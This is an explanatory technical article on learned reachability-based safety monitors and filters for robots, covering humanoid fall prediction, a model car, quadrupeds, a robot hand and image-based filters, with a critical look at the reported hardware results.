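A robot may take a second to fall after someone pushes it. For a learned safety value to predict the fall at the moment of the push, information about the fall has to propagate back through every time step in between. One-step learning is slow at this because each training target combines the current margin with the current estimate at the next state, so the information may move back only one step per round of updates. At 50 steps a second, it takes at least 50 rounds to reach the moment of the push. Any error in an estimate also enters the target computed from it.

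λ-Reachability, the method of Chen and colleagues, looks further ahead in the recorded motion. For each training state it draws a window of n steps, where n is random. After every step the window continues with probability λ, so its average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. With positive values meaning safe (Chen and colleagues use the opposite sign), the training target is

y = min(ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ₋₁, b)

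Here ℓₖ is the safety margin k steps later. With probability δⁿ, b is the network's current estimate at the end of the window. Otherwise b is a number so large that it never affects the minimum. If the robot falls within the window, the target includes the fall at once, whatever the network predicts.

The parameter δ replaces the discount factor γ. Because the target uses the network's own estimate only some of the time, the update is a contraction, with a factor of at most

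ρ = (1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

With λ and δ both at 0.99, the contraction factor is about 0.5, so seven updates reduce the error to below 1% of its initial value. The one-step discounted equation with γ = 0.99 takes 459 updates.

The bias also shrinks. For the earlier countdown example, with the failure m steps ahead and both parameters again at 0.99, Chen and colleagues' equation has the solution

V = 1 − 2 × 0.99ᵐ × (1 + 0.01m)

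This is positive from 167 steps on, compared with 69 steps for the discounted equation. At 50 steps a second, the method would miss failures more than 3.3 seconds away, whereas the discounted equation would miss those more than 1.4 seconds away. Chen and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed. In practice, they cap the window at 200 steps because recordings have finite length, and they list the resulting bias as an open problem.

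### A humanoid in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 joints. They first trained a walking policy, then ran 2,048 copies of the robot for 1,000 steps each and learned the safety value from these two million states. A random disturbance at the start of each episode pushed the robot towards failure. The balance task required the body to stay above 0.2 m and within 45 degrees of upright. Another version added slopes and stairs, and the network took 187 height measurements of the terrain as input. In the third task, the robot also had to avoid a 50 g ball that flew at it from 2 to 5 m away at 3 to 6 m/s.

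For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised reference directly on the lowest margin in the rest of each episode. It needs complete episodes and never uses its own estimates as targets. On flat ground, λ-Reachability had a false-safe rate of 0.21%, close to the reference's 0.09%, while the discounted one-step method had 49.31%. On slopes and stairs, the rates were 6.49% for λ-Reachability, 2.71% for the reference and 59.68% for the discounted one-step method.

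The window length accounts for most of the difference. With λ = 0.95, an average window of 20 steps, the rate on flat ground was only 0.38%. It rose to 31.91% with two steps and 47.42% with one. Lowering δ to 0.5 raised the rate less, to 17.54%, because the target then often leaves out what happens after the window.

The one-step results may understate how well the method can perform. Every network began by labelling all states safe and trained for only 2,000 steps. The copy of the network that supplied the one-step targets changed once every ten steps, and each time moved only 5% of the way towards the current network, so information about a distant fall had little chance to spread. The comparison is good evidence that networks learn faster with long windows, but it doesn't show how well one-step learning would perform after a much longer run.

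### The same method on a physical humanoid

The researchers pushed the physical G1 to disturb its balance and threw balls at it while motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the balls. They then applied safety values learned in simulation to the recordings. The table gives the false-safe rates.

| Method | Balance, simulation | Balance, robot | Balls, simulation | Balls, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
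| λ = 0.99 (100 steps) | 0.21% | 20.31% | 6.12% | 30.54% |
| λ = 0.95 (20 steps) | 0.38% | 20.31% | 9.15% | 31.83% |
| λ = 0.5 (2 steps) | 31.91% | 18.77% | 48.02% | 48.35% |
| λ = 0 (1 step) | 47.42% | 31.80% | 59.63% | 53.99% |
| Discounted, one step | 49.31% | 45.21% | 60.47% | 72.20% |
| Supervised reference | 0.09% | 19.92% | 2.05% | 23.21% |

The supervised reference learned directly from recorded outcomes, so slow or inaccurate updates can't explain its errors. On the robot, it still classified about a fifth of the failing states as safe. λ-Reachability's rate was only 0.4 percentage points higher for balance and 7 points higher for balls, at 30.54%. A better learning rule alone would therefore not eliminate these errors. Most of the remaining error probably comes from differences between the simulated training data and the robot, such as sensor noise and unmodelled motion.

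The simulation and hardware columns, however, come from different networks. For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues trained new networks on a model with 29 joints, to match their robot, and gave them five times as many training steps. They also varied the friction and the robot's mass while training the walking policy. The balance margin used only the body's tilt, and a ball within 0.3 m of the robot counted as a hit, because the robot could not sense contact. Several one-step and two-step rates are lower on the robot than in simulation, which a loss of accuracy in transfer could not cause, so the rise from 0.21% to 20.31% is only a rough measure of the gap between simulation and hardware.

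Long windows also lost their advantage in the balance test. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network trained on long windows relies on a predictable future, while the robot's own joint and orientation readings are noisy. A ball's flight is smooth and the cameras measured it well, so long windows still helped there. Chen and colleagues do not give the number of pushes or throws, so it is hard to say whether 18.77% is really better than 20.31%.

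A monitor is useful only if it warns early. Chen and colleagues measured how long before a failure the warning came on, as a share of the time from the start of the recording to the failure. For thrown balls, this share was 74% with λ-Reachability and 14% with the discounted method. A ball thrown from 4 m away at 5 m/s arrives after 0.8 seconds, so if the recording starts with the throw, the warnings would come about 0.6 and 0.1 seconds before the hit.

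The hardware results do not include a false-unsafe rate, so they do not measure how conservative the monitor is on the robot. A monitor that always warned would have a false-safe rate of zero and the longest possible warning time. Constant false alarms are unlikely, though, because λ-Reachability predicted margins closer to the recorded ones than the discounted method did.

### A monitor is not yet a filter

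λ-Reachability predicts whether one given walking policy will fail. It does not choose actions, and in these tests nothing intervened when the warning came on. To turn the monitor into a filter, a designer would need a fallback controller that can still save the robot at that moment, and the learned value says nothing about whether one exists.

In the braking example, suppose the task policy never brakes harder than 2 m/s². At 4 m/s it needs 4 m to stop, so a perfect monitor of that policy warns at 4 m from the wall. A fallback that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only 2 m, so it can stop with 2 m to spare. But if the task policy already brakes as hard as the vehicle can, the monitor warns exactly when no fallback can help. The better the monitored policy is at avoiding failure, the less time a fallback has to act after the warning. Chen and colleagues propose using their targets to train policies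 that maximise safety, which would supply the missing controller, but they have not yet done so.

### A model car with a delayed filter

The car in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* had a filter that acted while it drove. Like the simulated race car's filter, it used a safety value that the backward-window method learned from overhead images of the track. The filter sampled a batch of commands and simulated each for one step under the learned disturbance. Among the commands that kept the safety value from falling too fast, it chose the one closest to the task controller's command. If none qualified, the learned fallback policy took over. The researchers also lowered the safety value by a threshold from Lin and Bansal's statistical test.

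Feng, Sahin and colleagues trained the filter further on 20 scaled-down tracks, then tested it on a Rosmaster R2, a small remote-controlled car, on a track that was not in the training set. The car completed 10 laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, the task controller followed the racing line at full speed and collided three times in its first lap. The filter clearly prevented collisions when used with this controller. If the collision rate had been the same with and without it, there would have been less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of all three collisions falling in the one unfiltered lap out of 11.

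How reliably the car avoids collisions is much less certain. By the zero-failure formula, ten laps without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per lap, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the laps are independent, but the car repeated the same track under the same conditions. More laps of that track would not reveal a fault that appears only on another kind of corner.

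The physical test also demanded less of the car's sensors than ordinary driving does. The car mapped the track during a slow warm-up lap. Motion-capture cameras then supplied its position, because the onboard laser scanner delivered only seven readings a second and lost the car's position at higher speeds. A laptop beside the track did all the computing and sent commands over Wi-Fi. Computing and communication together took about 50 ms.

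During that time the car moves on while the command is still on its way:

| | At 1.5 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 50 ms | 7.5 cm | 50 cm |
| Sideways movement if the heading is 10 degrees off | 1.3 cm | 8.7 cm |
| Braking distance at 9.5 m/s² | 12 cm | 5.3 m |

The physical car could reach at most 1.5 m/s, while the simulated car reached 10 m/s in races. The braking row uses the simulated car's limit, which the physical car may not match. The 50 ms delay adds about 60% to the braking distance at 1.5 m/s but only 10% at 10 m/s. The absolute distance also matters, though, because the track's width is fixed. At 10 m/s the filter acts on a position half a metre out of date, which is more than the 33 cm between the simulated car's axles. A program could predict where the car will be 50 ms later, but the prediction would again depend on the model.

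Feng, Sahin and colleagues instead allowed for such errors through the disturbance bound. The network takes this bound as an input, so the user can adjust the filter's caution without retraining. They set it to 0.2 on the physical car, twice the value in the simulated races. At 1.5 m/s, this lets the disturbance push the car sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, which turns its path by about 18 degrees. The large bound is probably much of the reason the filter worked on the physical car despite the delay and a difference in the controls. The network had learned to command acceleration and steering rate, but the car accepted speeds and turning rates.

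The speed limit also kept the car out of the most difficult conditions. The training model assumes that the wheels never slide sideways below 1.5 m/s and includes tyre slip only above that. The ten laps therefore did not test tyre slip, the part of the model that matters most when a fast car loses its grip.

### Filters for quadrupeds

A filter for a walking robot can leave balance to the walking controller and supervise only where the robot goes. Lin, Peng and Bansal took this approach in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (IEEE Transactions on Robotics, 2026). Their network predicts the safety value for the obstacles in view from a laser scan of the surroundings and an estimate of how far the robot departs from its model. They tested the filter on a Unitree Go1 quadruped with several task controllers, in surroundings the network had not been trained on.

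The quadruped's network gives a new value as soon as the estimated disturbance changes, whereas the Berkeley quadrotors had to recompute their safe set in flight. The network learned many safe sets in advance, so its errors can vary between rooms and disturbances. The filter covers only navigation, so the robot can still fall while following a safe route.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) also trains networks to give a safety value for whatever obstacles the robot observes. Like Jang and Xiao's network, they learn only a correction to subtract from the margin, so a learning error can never place an obstacle inside the safe set, but it can still make the robot brake too late. For the vehicle 3 m from a wall at 6 m/s, the right correction is the braking distance of 4.5 m. If the network predicts 2 m, the safety value is 3 −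 2 = +1 m, and the vehicle appears safe although it will crash.

In hardware experiments on ground and aerial robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than methods based on geometry or hand-designed rules, especially around moving obstacles. Four of the five methods learn from values computed by a grid solver, which restricts them to simple robot models. The fifth searches over extreme control inputs instead and handles models with up to 13 state variables.

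### Simulating the fallback against an adversary

Gameplay filters do cover balance. In *Gameplay Filters* (2024), Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues train a fallback policy, much as in ISAACS, together with an adversary that applies the most damaging disturbances it can find. Like other backup-based filters, the resulting filter checks each proposed action at run time by simulating the fallback from the state that action leads to, but in this simulation the learned adversary also pushes the robot.

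Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues used a model with 36 state variables, three times as many as the usual quadrotor model, and tested the filter on two kinds of quadruped. People tugged at the robots, which also walked over terrain that the model did not include. Reinforcement learning against an adversary can thus produce a usable fallback for a physical robot with many state variables, although ISAACS failed completely at the simulated quadrotor gate.

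A poor fallback makes the filter too cautious, as with any backup-based filter, and a weak adversary makes it too permissive. Suppose a disturbance can push the braking vehicle towards the wall at up to 2 m/s², but the learned adversary pushes at only half that strength. At 4 m/s, the simulated vehicle stops within 2.67 m, so the filter would accept a state 3 m from the wall, although the vehicle needs 4 m to stop under the full disturbance. The simulation must also finish within one control cycle, and it cannot detect a failure beyond its horizon.

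Unlike the trajectory certificate of Li and colleagues, a gameplay filter does not guarantee safety under all bounded disturbances, but it avoids the exponentially growing safety margin that makes such certificates restrictive over long horizons. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how close the learned adversary comes to the worst case, which nobody can compute exactly for a model with 36 variables.

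### A robot hand with and without a filter

The largest hardware test in this group concerns dropped objects. Chuang and colleagues trained a LEAP hand, which has four fingers and 16 motorised joints, to move an object to a requested position and orientation. They used a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck, and held the hand in six orientations, including palm down. The hand attempted 4,800 goals in runs of 50, with 10 seconds per goal, for a total of 13.3 hours. Every version of the controller received the same goals.

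One version of the policy got the object's position from motion-capture cameras, and the other used only images from a depth camera on the wrist. A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians of it.

| Tracking | Filter | Goals reached | Drops in 1,200 goals | Mean time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 95.2% | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture | Yes | 91.5% | 4 | 465 s |
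| Depth camera | No | 71.8% | 88 | 228 s |
| Depth camera | Yes | 66.7% | 46 | 354 s |

The last column counts a run without any drop as 500 seconds. With motion capture, only 4 of the 20 drops occurred in the filtered half. If the filter had made no difference and drops were independent, the probability of 4 or fewer would be 0.6%, so the improvement is probably real. There was still one drop every 50 minutes with the filter, compared with one every 12.5 minutes without it.

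The filter, which adds a learned correction to each of the task policy's actions, earns a reward in training at every time step until the object falls:

r = 1 / (1 + w‖c‖²/16)

Here c is the list of corrections to the 16 joints, and w sets how much they reduce the reward. With w = 0.5, the value used in the main hardware test, correcting every joint by half the maximum action reduces the reward for that step by 11%. At w = 2 the same correction reduces it by 33%, and at w = 0 it has no effect on the reward. The network was trained on a range of values of w, so the user can change w without retraining.

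This objective rewards going a long time without a drop, averaged over the simulator's randomness. It includes neither a worst-case disturbance nor the lowest future margin, so the result is not a safety value and does not define a safe set. The drop figures are evidence that learned filters can work on complicated hands, but they provide little evidence about reachability.

Chuang and colleagues compared their filter with reachability-based ones only in simulation, using the rubber duck. Without a filter, the hand dropped the duck in 9.1% of goals and reached 92.1% of them. With their filter, it dropped the duck in 4.5% of goals and reached 91.3%. With a reachability filter that changed the action as little as possible, the hand had a similar drop rate of 4.8% but reached only 82% of goals. With one that switched to a fallback policy, it dropped the duck in 8.2% of goals and reached 79.3%.

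They suggest that this is because many drops begin with a barely visible change in finger motion, in a grip that seems stable. A reachability filter has to detect the danger before it intervenes, whereas the correcting network adjusts every action a little. Both reachability filters also used the older discounted equation, which has a known bias. The comparison covers one object and one research group's versions of the competing methods, so it does not rule out a better reachability filter.

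### Where transfer to the hand worked and failed

With motion capture, the hand reached about as many goals as in simulation and dropped objects no more often. Chuang and colleagues had measured one of the hand's motors on a test bench, fitted a friction model to it, and matched the simulated joint and camera delays to the real ones. They also varied friction, masses and sensor noise widely during training. The loss of accuracy seen on the humanoid is therefore not inevitable, at least for a task policy with good information about the object.

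Using the depth camera, the policy reached 95% of goals with the lightbulb and 88% with the duck, as it had in simulation. It reached only 54% with the knife and 50% with the wineglass, compared with 90% and 84% in simulation. The position estimates for these two objects contained occasional large errors that did not occur in simulation. These errors also made the filter less effective. It reduced drops of the wineglass only from 51 to 40, but drops of the other three objects from 37 to 6.

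The filter also became less useful outside its training conditions. It still helped when the arm swung the hand around. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without it. In 3 of 10 trials with the lightbulb held high above the palm, the filter kept the bulb in the hand but stopped it from turning. The filter made performance worse in tasks that combined arm and hand. The hand placed the duck upright in 3 of 10 trials with the filter and 7 of 10 without it. The filter was trained only to prevent drops, so its training did not reward letting a difficult task continue.

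### Filters on learned image representations

Many failures cannot be measured as a simple distance. For example, a robot carrying an open bag should not spill its contents, but it would be difficult to define a safety margin for a spill using positions and velocities. Filters on learned representations instead use a neural network to compress camera images into a list of numbers, which the reachability calculation uses as the state.

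In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy learn both the state and the failure set. A network predicts how compressed images will change under the robot's actions, and a classifier decides which of them show a failure. The safety value is computed from these predicted sequences. They tested the resulting safety filter on a physical robot arm, including on a task where it had to avoid spilling the contents of a bag.

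Learning the failure set introduces an error that the usual tests cannot detect. If the classifier labels a small spill as safe, the safety value can be exactly right for the learned failure set and still permit spills. Testing the safety value against the same classifier would give a false-safe rate of zero, so someone has to label the real outcomes independently.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) aims to protect different robots with one filter, because the same hand movement can be safe for one arm and drive another arm's elbow into an obstacle. Its network learns the state from camera images and the position and motion of every arm segment, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints. The failure set is specified by hand, using the distance between spheres around the robot's parts and a box around the obstacle as the margin. The paper also mentions language-conditioned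 filters, in which a single learned value covers several safety rules and a sentence specifies which rule applies.

Tabbara and colleagues tested CrossSafe only in simulation and left hardware tests to future work. Five simulated two-armed robots each performed five tasks with a drinks carton in the way. The task controller planned its movements without accounting for the carton.

| | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
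|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

The filter transferred partly to new robots. A filter trained only on robots with six joints per arm reduced collisions on the one robot with seven from 66% to 60.4%. On another robot left out of training, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56%.

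A filter that still allows collisions in 40% of episodes would not protect a real robot. One likely cause of these collisions is the training target, which uses the older discounted equation with γ = 0.9. In the countdown example, this discount makes a state seven steps before a failure look safe. Seven steps last 0.28 seconds at CrossSafe's 25 steps a second, so the filter may often have intervened too late.

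Computing time would be another obstacle on a physical robot. One evaluation took 73 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, but at 25 steps a second each control cycle lasts only 40 ms. A simulation can pause during the evaluation, but a real arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel almost 4 cm in that time. The large pretrained network that processes the images takes up most of the time, so computing the safety value faster would not solve the problem on its own.

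### Robots in regular use

All the physical robots described here ran in experiments, and there seems to be no published operating record for a learned reachability filter on a robot that does everyday work. The hand has the longest record, at 13.3 hours, but the filter was active for only half of that time, and people reset the hand whenever it dropped an object or got stuck. The F-16's ground-collision system is in service, but it uses a fixed recovery manoeuvre and an aircraft model instead of a learned safety value, so its record can't show how often a neural network would miss a danger after months of wear, repairs and changing surroundings.
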